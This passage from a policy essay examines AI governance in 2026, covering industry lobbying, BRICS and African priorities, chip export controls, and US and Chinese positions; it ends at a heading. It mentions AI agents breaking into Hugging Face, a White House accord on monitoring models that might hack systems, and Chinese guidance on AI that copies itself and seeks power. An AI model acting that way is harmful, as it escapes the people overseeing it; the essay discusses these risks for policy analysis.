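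CeSIA has the same complaint about binding law. Its *Attachez vos ceintures* observes that nobody may sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe until an outside body has certified it, whereas the makers of the most powerful AI models assess themselves against limits of acceptable risk that they chose. This is close to what the capture argument predicts, since the companies wrote the first safety frameworks and legislators then required companies to have them.

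Amodei and CeSIA both compare AI with banking but draw opposite lessons. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* points out that before the 2008 crash, some financial firms took part in a voluntary programme whose supervisors could examine the books but could not order changes, and that rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose products they rated. So access matters less than whether anyone can act on what evaluators find and who pays the evaluators.

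The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* questions who would choose the evaluators at Anthropic, and objects to a standards body that companies would run and finance. Hassabis had proposed such a body, modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. The American Conservative notes that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that foundation, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is the company's president, Amodei's sister. METR takes no money from AI companies, so that tie is indirect. The magazine also reports a contract under which Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, which is a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent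 evaluators*, says that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. That is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had, although it depends on an agreement, not a law.

The companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. According to CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, Anthropic dropped its promise in early 2026 not to train or deploy a model until it had shown that its safety measures were sufficient. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 extinction statement Amodei had signed, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped promise and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than a thousand people signed within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel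 and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

The statement is awkward for both sides. If the language of extinction mainly served the companies, the organisation that did most to spread it would be unlikely to make such an attack. But the attack also concerns a promise that did not hold under competition, and people who distrust voluntary rules expect such promises to fail.

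### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives than their essays are. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support or oppose them. In 2024 OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta, an established rival whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement as the chiefs of the other two had, reported more than $24 million. The companies' positions on particular proposals are more revealing than their spending.

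| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024), on catastrophic risk, later vetoed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025), which the Senate rejected | Opposed it | Asked Washington for relief from state laws | Lobbied for it |
| California's SB 53 (2025), now in force | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead | Lobbied against it |
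| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Refused to sign |

AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of future danger helps to hold off present rules. OpenAI's record fits this argument better than the simple version of capture, in which a leading firm welcomes rules that burden its rivals. OpenAI warned of extinction in 2023, but a year later it resisted the strongest binding bill instead of welcoming it. In 2022, according to documents that TIME obtained, it had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. That lobbying fits AlgorithmWatch's argument less well because it came before the warning.

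Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with both a sincere fear of extinction and a wish to burden its rivals. Its requests over SB 1047 are more informative. It asked the legislature to drop a proposed new state regulator and to rely more on liability after a catastrophe than on enforcement before one. A company hoping to capture a regulator would be unlikely to ask the state not to create it. But the request also weakened the bill, which served the company's ordinary interest in lighter regulation.

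Political donations show a similar split. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a fund for candidates who favour light regulation. He gave his own money. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

OpenAI's public position has since changed. In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all put similar proposals for regulating frontier AI in writing for the first time. According to Mondaq, OpenAI has asked Britain for AI-specific rules with a central role for the AI Security Institute. On 30 November Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for laboratories to have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.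 No legislature has yet voted on a bill that would test this position.

### Outside testing and independent scientists

Defenders of the companies can point to what they have said and done. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Opening a company to inspection is a bigger commitment than making such a remark. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators the day Amodei announced it. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic recently delayed the start of work on its next model by six weeks. However, Mondaq reports that Anthropic did not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute for testing before release, the first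 time a developer had held back a major model. Taking part in outside testing that a company can skip is weak evidence that it is willing to accept rules.

Independent people, including Bengio, have given the same warning. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, which CeSIA coordinated, has the support of 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Nine days before Amodei's first essay, the sponsors of the strictest state AI laws asked laboratories to slow down in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). More than 1,200 laboratory employees had petitioned Washington in July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), though many of them probably own shares in the companies.

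This is strong evidence against the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell their products. It is weaker evidence about the rules, since a real danger can still produce rules that suit the largest firms. The outsiders and the companies have moved closer on requiring government permission than on liability. Bengio wants licences, and Amodei now accepts something similar, since he would let the government block training. But the Future of Life Institute demands liability for companies and their executives, while Amodei's five principles for legislation cover risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and pacing, but not liability. In the Paris Call, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, governments promise to clarify liability only for large-scale damage, which would not cover a patient who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice.

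## The objection that it sets aside the interests of non-Western states

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, BRICS leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi that asked for wider access to AI. BRICS is a diplomatic group of eleven states: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* reported the two events together and concluded that the West worries about AI wiping out humanity while the rest of the world wants access to it.

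Leaders and scholars from poorer countries rarely attack the extinction warning by name. They say that jobs, skills, languages and access to AI come first for them, and that they should not have to live under rules other people wrote. They suspect that slowing AI now would keep today's leading countries ahead.

### What leaders and scholars ask for

Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes passages on AI from the 140-point New Delhi declaration. In them, the leaders call AI an "immense opportunity" for growth and say that cooperation should widen access while keeping the technology safe and reliable. "Mitigating potential risks" comes last in a list that also includes energy efficiency and "social good". The dangers Mint reports are ones people already face, such as cybercrime, misinformation, deepfakes, and AI models that misrepresent cultures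 poorly covered in their training data.

The leaders also promised to carry out a statement on AI governance that BRICS had issued in July 2025. In it they say that every country, however poor, has a right to develop AI as well as use it. They want the United Nations to lead on the rules and complain that the many competing initiatives may worsen a "legitimacy gap". They ask for training data in more languages, for help with skills, components and research funding, and for protection of workers whose jobs AI changes or removes. They also warn against technical standards that shut smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

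The words "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in the BRICS leaders' 2025 statement, but the leaders do call for prudence about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. They write that if only a few actors held it, inequality could grow and countries could become dependent in new ways. This concern is compatible with Bengio's fear that such a system could escape from its owners, and he named concentration of power as a major threat when he briefed the Security Council. The missing words are weak evidence of what any one BRICS government believes, since eleven governments with very different interests had to agree on the text.

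Individual leaders were blunter at the United Nations later that month. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or be handed standards they had barely helped to shape, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, said badly governed AI could displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on foreign technologies and rules. He also thought well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services.

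India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that every nation had the right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them. In the same speech he said the Global South was in crisis over food, fuel, fertiliser and finance, as reported in Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA*. A few days earlier he had urged other developing countries to make sure their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India, though he seems to have meant much more than AI.

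The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the debate, said that many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits from it and who bears the risks.

These remarks are about which problems should come first and who decides, not whether advanced AI is dangerous, so better evidence that AI could kill everyone would not answer them.

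Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, explain why reliance on foreign technology troubles people in non-Western countries. Companies in a few places train AI mostly on data from Western settings, so a hospital in Lagos that buys such a system may find that it fits local conditions badly. The payment also helps a foreign company build its next model, while a Nigerian developer loses a customer. Rules also spread from abroad. The EU's data protection law has become a model far beyond Europe, a pattern scholars call the Brussels effect, and Okolo and Raji expect the same of its AI Act. Countries that copy EU rules may have different social norms and too few officials to enforce the rules.

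African governments' own list of dangers is quite different from those in the Seoul texts. Okolo and Raji describe four groups of risks in the African Union's 2024 strategy: damage to the environment; faults in AI systems, such as bias; social effects, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI; and harm to African values and knowledge. The strategy treats going without AI as a danger, but extinction has no obvious place in its list. The Union endorsed the strategy two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and might add to the list today.

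### What poorer countries would give up

Estimates of what AI could do for poorer countries differ widely. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) thought AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade, under the right circumstances. A month later the World Bank said AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in ten years, if they acted quickly on electricity, internet connections and skills.

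A rough calculation shows how much depends on which estimate is right. Suppose the IMF's gain builds up evenly, from 0.4% of output in the first year to 4% in the tenth. The ten years' gains would total 22% of one year's output. American regulators value preventing a death at more than a hundred times annual output per person. If Africans valued their own lives at a hundred times African output per person, an extra extinction risk of 0.22% would cancel the gain. Economists often assume a lower ratio in poorer countries, and at a ratio of fifty it would take an extra risk of 0.44%.

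In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the general forecasters' median estimate of 0.38% falls between these two figures, and the AI experts' 3% is well above both. If the IMF's estimate is right, an African government that believed the AI experts should want a slowdown even if it meant giving up the entire gain. But under the World Bank's estimate, incomes would multiply several times over, so the same government could reasonably accept a much larger risk.

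But a slowdown would not forfeit the entire gain, because nobody proposes withdrawing existing models. Electricity, connections and skills do not depend on how fast AI labs train new models. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to Okolo and Raji, and the pause of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would hardly change that. The complaint about priorities therefore applies more strongly to money and officials' attention than to the slowdown.

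### Whether a slowdown keeps the leaders in front

The Irish Times reports that Amodei wanted any global slowdown to protect "the lead of the US and its allies", and that he asked Washington to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. This gives governments outside that group some reason to suspect that a slowdown would keep them from catching up.

Whether it would work that way depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading country's best models score 100 on some scale, a follower's score 60, and both improve by 20 points a year. These numbers are invented, and the table shows where the two countries would stand after five years.

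| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Nobody may go above 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Nobody may improve by more than 10 a year | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| The same speed limit, while chip controls hold the follower to 5 a year | 150 | 85 | 65 |

If every country faces the same ceiling on AI capability, followers can catch up completely, which they would never do without a rule. A prohibition on superintelligence, like the one proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, is such a ceiling, so India or Brazil might gain from it relative to the United States. The leader would still reach the ceiling first, after one year rather than the followers' three, and could use the years between to win customers.

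A common speed limit leaves the gap unchanged. Adding chip controls widens it, and that combination is the closest of the four to what Amodei proposed with regard to China. The suspicion about the present order is therefore reasonable as applied to his plan, but mistaken about slowing down in general.

In the example, followers have to do all the work themselves, but in practice they can download open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. The day after the BRICS declaration, Xi promised to help set up an open-source AI community for the group.

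### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a safety agreement can divide countries permanently. Under it, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the rest gave up the right to have any. Only a state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. In exchange for the others' promise, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliged every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning these weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

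Inspection rules also favour the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept only the inspections they volunteer for. In 2023, Altman and his colleagues proposed an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an example that the United States and India see very differently.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear sales. India had little access to that trade until the group exempted it in 2008. An Indian diplomat who hears proposals to license AI and control its key materials will probably think of this history.

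An AI treaty could repeat the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states if it let companies keep the models they had trained by a certain date and required everyone else to ask permission. It could avoid this by applying the same limits and inspections to American and Chinese laboratories as to all others. A country might also lose more by giving up the most advanced AI than by giving up nuclear weapons, since AI could be useful in hospitals and on farms.

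Many countries resent the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but nearly every country has joined it, partly because governments did not want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons. A country without a frontier AI laboratory could likewise accept an unequal AI treaty because it feared uncontrolled AI more than it disliked the inequality.

### Chips

The grievance is most concrete over export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it required licences for sales to dozens of other countries, including the UAE, to stop resale. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy American chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Everyone else, including India, Kenya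 and South Africa, faced limits on how many they could have. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply, but by then governments knew which group Washington had put them in.

At a UN Security Council debate on 24 November 2026, India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, asked countries to address "technology denial" and the use of technology for "strategic one-upmanship through export control and licensing regimes", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). In the same speech he said that the risks of AI were real and that countries must address them "without any hesitation", so he was objecting to a remedy and not to the claim that AI is dangerous.

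American officials have justified chip controls mainly by military rivalry with China, so the extinction warning did not create this grievance, though it may make the grievance harder to settle. Any scheme to verify a limit on frontier models would probably rely on tracking chips. India would have little to complain about if the scheme registered every large data centre, including those in Texas and Virginia. But if it worked by refusing sales, it would be the regime Harish described, with human survival as an additional justification.

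### What African governments have written

Speeches at the UN are short and worded for the occasion, but more systematic evidence exists for Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries (their introduction says twelve) and the Union. They read each text in full and coded it by hand, because they judged the texts too few and too varied in length and type to sort by topic with software.

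They coded the strategies on four dimensions:

- **Tone:** whether the text treats AI enthusiastically as an opportunity, instrumentally as a tool that needs managing, or cautiously.
- **Development:** how strongly it presents AI as a driver of economic change.
- **Safety:** how prominent risk and governance are.
- **Depth:** how specific it is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

They sorted the speeches and statements into three groups. "Development champions" present AI as a source of growth and say little about risk. "Governance advocates" emphasise ethics and regulation. "Strategic balancers" have strong ambitions for development and also discuss risk seriously.

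Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate risks, such as disinformation, bias, surveillance and cybercrime, come from AI already in use. Structural risks develop more slowly and are harder to govern. They include power concentrating in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Human extinction would fall under the last of these.

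| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in statements | Type of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
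| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low | Development champion |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |

All the strategies rate "high" on development, and so do the statements of every government except Morocco's, which rate "medium". Safety ratings vary much more, and the strategies of six of the thirteen countries rate "low". When governments do discuss safety, they overwhelmingly mean proximate risks, and Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of structural risks anywhere.

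Non-Western governments may focus on AI's immediate harms because these have identifiable victims, often politicians, and fit existing laws. Altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election. Many governments also have more urgent problems. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks ordinary access to electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

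The coding has limits, some of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. Strategies often promise more than governments can deliver, and the 35 statements leave out some texts because of language. There are only about three statements for each government or organisation, so a single speech could change a rating. Iluobe and Selvan do not say whether they coded the texts separately and compared results, which is the usual check on this kind of work. In their discussion, they group Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption, but in their table they rate its strategy medium-high on safety.

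Kenya's strategy raises a larger doubt. Iluobe and Selvan cite its treatment of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as examples of proximate concerns. But they define structural safety to include the concentration of power, and elsewhere they count dependence on foreign technology as structural too. Another reader might have coded these passages as structural and found that African governments do discuss structural risks, though different ones from those that worry people in San Francisco.

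The finding that development comes first is more robust, because it is so uniform that recoding a few documents would not overturn it. But it does not show that Africa is unusual, since Iluobe and Selvan did not code any European or American texts for comparison. They say that Africa is not alone in putting adoption before governance, and the rich countries at the Paris summit did much the same.

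### African and Asian support for early rules

Iluobe and Selvan think that African governments are making a mistake by postponing discussion of advanced AI. Once a country has built its infrastructure and adopted its standards, changing them is hard, so governments that wait will have fewer choices later. They warn of dependence on other people's rules as well as their technology. This makes the objection a reason to take part, since governments that stay silent on advanced AI because others dominate the subject leave it to those others. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge helpful discussions at a conference of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, and this may have influenced what they regard as neglect.

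They cite a 2026 paper by Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, with their many languages and weaker infrastructure. A tester who asks for dangerous instructions only in English does not learn whether the model would refuse the same request in Amharic. If African governments take no part in designing such tests, nobody may notice this gap until someone exploits it. Okolo co-wrote that paper and also criticises the spread of Western rules, so the same researcher can hold both concerns.

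Some Asian scientists have also treated catastrophic risk as their own concern. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Bengio and Hinton in a 2024 article in *Science* about managing extreme risks from AI. They are a small group from one elite university, so their participation shows only that the concern is not confined to the West.

The strongest reply came from inside BRICS, when South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told the New Delhi summit on 13 September 2026 to "listen carefully" to the developers of the most powerful systems. In his *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he repeated their warnings about biological weapons and systems that people might find difficult to control. He named Amodei and agreed with him that AI companies need outside checks, audits and government authority. He proposed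 that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents and safeguards that grow stronger as models become more capable.

Unlike Amodei's proposal, Ramaphosa's had another part. According to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*, he wanted developing countries to invest in their own AI capacity at the same time, and he backed Xi's plan for a shared BRICS system of AI tools. He thus accepted much of the safety argument and combined it with the demand for access to AI. He spoke a day after the leaders had adopted their declaration, too late to change the text.

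Nine days after adopting the BRICS declaration, South Africa and the UAE signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control. Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and Bahrain also signed. South Africa and Kazakhstan have unusual experience with the nuclear bargain because both gave up nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built, and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia.

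These signatures are better evidence than speeches, because the Call asks for something definite. But signing was easy for these governments, since most of the mandatory testing would fall on companies in other countries. Kenya and South Africa are both governance advocates in Iluobe and Selvan's classification, so their signing is less surprising. They were the only original signatories among Africa's 54 countries, and there were none from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. Of the seven governments named above, only Bahrain was on the official list when the more demanding Paris Call came out in November.

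### Whether "Western" describes the divide

Ramaphosa's speech does not fit the headline of the Irish Times article that reports it, which suggests that the West is afraid of AI and everyone else is eager. The position of the most powerful Western government does not fit it either. President Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to The Straits Times, and told the General Assembly that they were vastly overblown. The BRICS leaders are closer to Bengio's position than Trump is, since they at least want the United Nations to govern AI.

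Russia still uses the word "West" to discredit the safety discussion. On 24 September its mission to the UN warned that Western countries, which it said predominate in the Security Council, might impose a self-serving approach on everyone to secure their lead in AI, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. The complaint is weak coming from Russia, because Western states hold six of the Council's fifteen seats, a resolution needs nine votes, and Russia can veto any resolution. Countries without a veto have a better case for preferring the General Assembly. In *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), all members call for more developing countries on the Council, and Russia and China repeat their support for a greater role for Brazil and India.

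Okolo and Raji use "Western" loosely too. They criticise Western control of AI and its rules, but their list of companies that set the terms for everyone else includes Baidu, a Chinese company, alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. "Western" describes control of the rules better than control of the technology. Europeans wrote the AI Act, and thirteen of the twenty countries behind the Call for Control are Canada, Australia and European states. Frontier companies are nearly all in the United States or China, so France and Brazil have much the same position on the technology.

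The American chip rule of January 2025 divided Western states too. Finland and Norway were among the eighteen favoured allies, but Poland and Portugal, both members of the EU and NATO, were in the restricted group with India and Kenya. Which side a country is on depends on the issue. Kenya sides with Norway on testing frontier models, but the chip rule would have restricted Kenya's purchases and not Norway's.

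## The positions of the United States and China

Nearly all frontier AI companies are in the United States or China, and neither government signed the Call for Control. President Trump's administration rejects global rules on AI. China's government says it wants them, provided the United Nations makes them. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI accidents.

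### The American case

Trump ridiculed warnings that AI could "kill us all" in his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said he would not "stifle growth" in a technology that many people expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and described AI as a race against China that the United States was leading "by a lot" and had to win. But he also said "we have to be careful", according to Financial Express' *Trump’s UN Speech*. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or put it under new global bodies.

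The administration's first claim is that people overstate the danger. Vice President Vance gave a better reason for thinking so than Trump did. He told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that when large companies ask for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the companies. That is a fair question, but the answer would not show how dangerous AI is. The administration's own experts do not treat the subject as a hoax. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on controlling models and tests for national security risks.

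A second argument is that rules written before anyone understands the technology will be bad. The release of ChatGPT left the first draft of the EU's AI Act out of date, and a treaty would be much harder to correct than a statute. Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the approval of a majority of its members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and the members have never amended it.

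This is a good argument against detailed rules but a poor one against reporting requirements, because governments come to understand a technology through such reports. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the federal government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Kratsios also argued that each country should make its own rules. According to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), he told other governments that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans and that "you should do the same for your people". He recommended "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". His argument has some merit because any regulator needs engineers who understand frontier models, a new international body would have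 to hire them from national regulators, and voters can remove their own legislators but not UN officials. He could also point to work already under way, such as testing new models with the laboratories and coordinating repairs to software flaws.

At home, though, Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and Trump has set out to challenge the states that have. American advice to other countries is not entirely consistent either. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington that countries should not try to build every layer of the technology within their own borders. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he instead proposed "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. A government that followed both officials would probably have its own data centres running American models on American chips.

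The administration's remaining worry is that a global regulator would slow growth and make the United States lose its lead. A body inside the UN would give China and Russia a say over American laboratories. Countries without frontier companies could vote for strict limits knowing that others would bear most of the burden. These are serious reasons to be careful about how such a body would make decisions. But Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, American companies could pause for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei later proposed, even if China did not, and still be ahead.

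Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. If chatbots are called superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 proposal to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a proposal to prohibit chatbots. American officials also lose the usual word for what the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement feared.

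### The White House accord with the companies

A week after ridiculing the warnings, Trump signed an accord on safety with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The conservative outlet The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to make sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
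- an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor to check it again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The phrase about hacking covers the break-in at Hugging Face more clearly than California's law does. The president who had just called the warnings a hoax therefore signed a promise to prevent one of the dangers people were warning about.

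The accord has no penalty for breaking it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei said on the day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

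Meta signed, although it had refused to sign the European Code of Practice and had lobbied against California's law. This suggests that the company objects less to audits than to enforceable ones. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. With a fine attached, the steps would be stricter than anything now in force in the United States.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. None of these deadlines had passed yet, so outsiders had nothing to check.

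Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, but the United States was not among the first endorsers of the Paris Call. It had earlier signed the New Delhi declaration, which was vaguer.

### The Chinese case

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios. He said AI was "a shared asset for all humanity" and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and of forming cliques that push other countries to use their technology instead of China's. He warned that this would split technical standards and endanger global security. He also said technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

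The next day President Xi Jinping said at the White House that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's remarks do not support that claim about China. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that Trump's position contrasts even with Xi's.

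China has held this position for some years. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which gives equal weight to development and security, calls for AI to stay under human control, and supports discussing an international governing institution within the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. American policy has been less steady. Biden's government wrote the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions.

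The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means safety. Officials use it when discussing models that give wrong medical advice, stolen models, and text that the Communist Party considers a threat to social stability. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a government security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. The United States has no similar national assessment, but the Chinese one mostly covers a model's output and hardly addresses whether the model could escape its developers' control.

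Extinction appears in Chinese official writing, though in a technical document and not in leaders' speeches. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, lists among future risks AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people. The second version, published a year later, includes a principle of guarding against a loss of control that could threaten human survival and development. This is much closer to the 2023 extinction statement than anything the Trump administration has published.

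The framework is guidance, and Chinese companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It is therefore modest evidence of what Xi's government believes, and better evidence that Chinese specialists can raise loss of control in official documents without embarrassment. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to discuss the subject would also not have to borrow a Western term for it.

China's interests fit its principles rather well. It has far less computing capacity than the United States, so it would gain from rules that restrained the United States or loosened controls on chips. It can count on the support of many developing countries in the General Assembly and has a veto in the Security Council. These interests don't show that its concern is insincere, just as Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't show that Amodei is lying.

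A harder problem is that China's support for open-source AI conflicts with its aim of keeping AI "always" under human control. Fu called for open-source AI, which has made Chinese models popular in poorer countries, where developers can adapt and run them. But a company cannot switch off downloaded copies of its model, so it cannot guarantee that they stay under human control. China would have to limit what companies may release openly, at least for the most dangerous models, or accept exceptions to human control.

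China also stayed out of the Call for Control, even though the signatories asked UN members to explore an international institution much like the one Xi had supported. The most likely obstacle is verification, which could mean foreigners inspecting Chinese laboratories, but this is a guess.

### What the two presidents agreed

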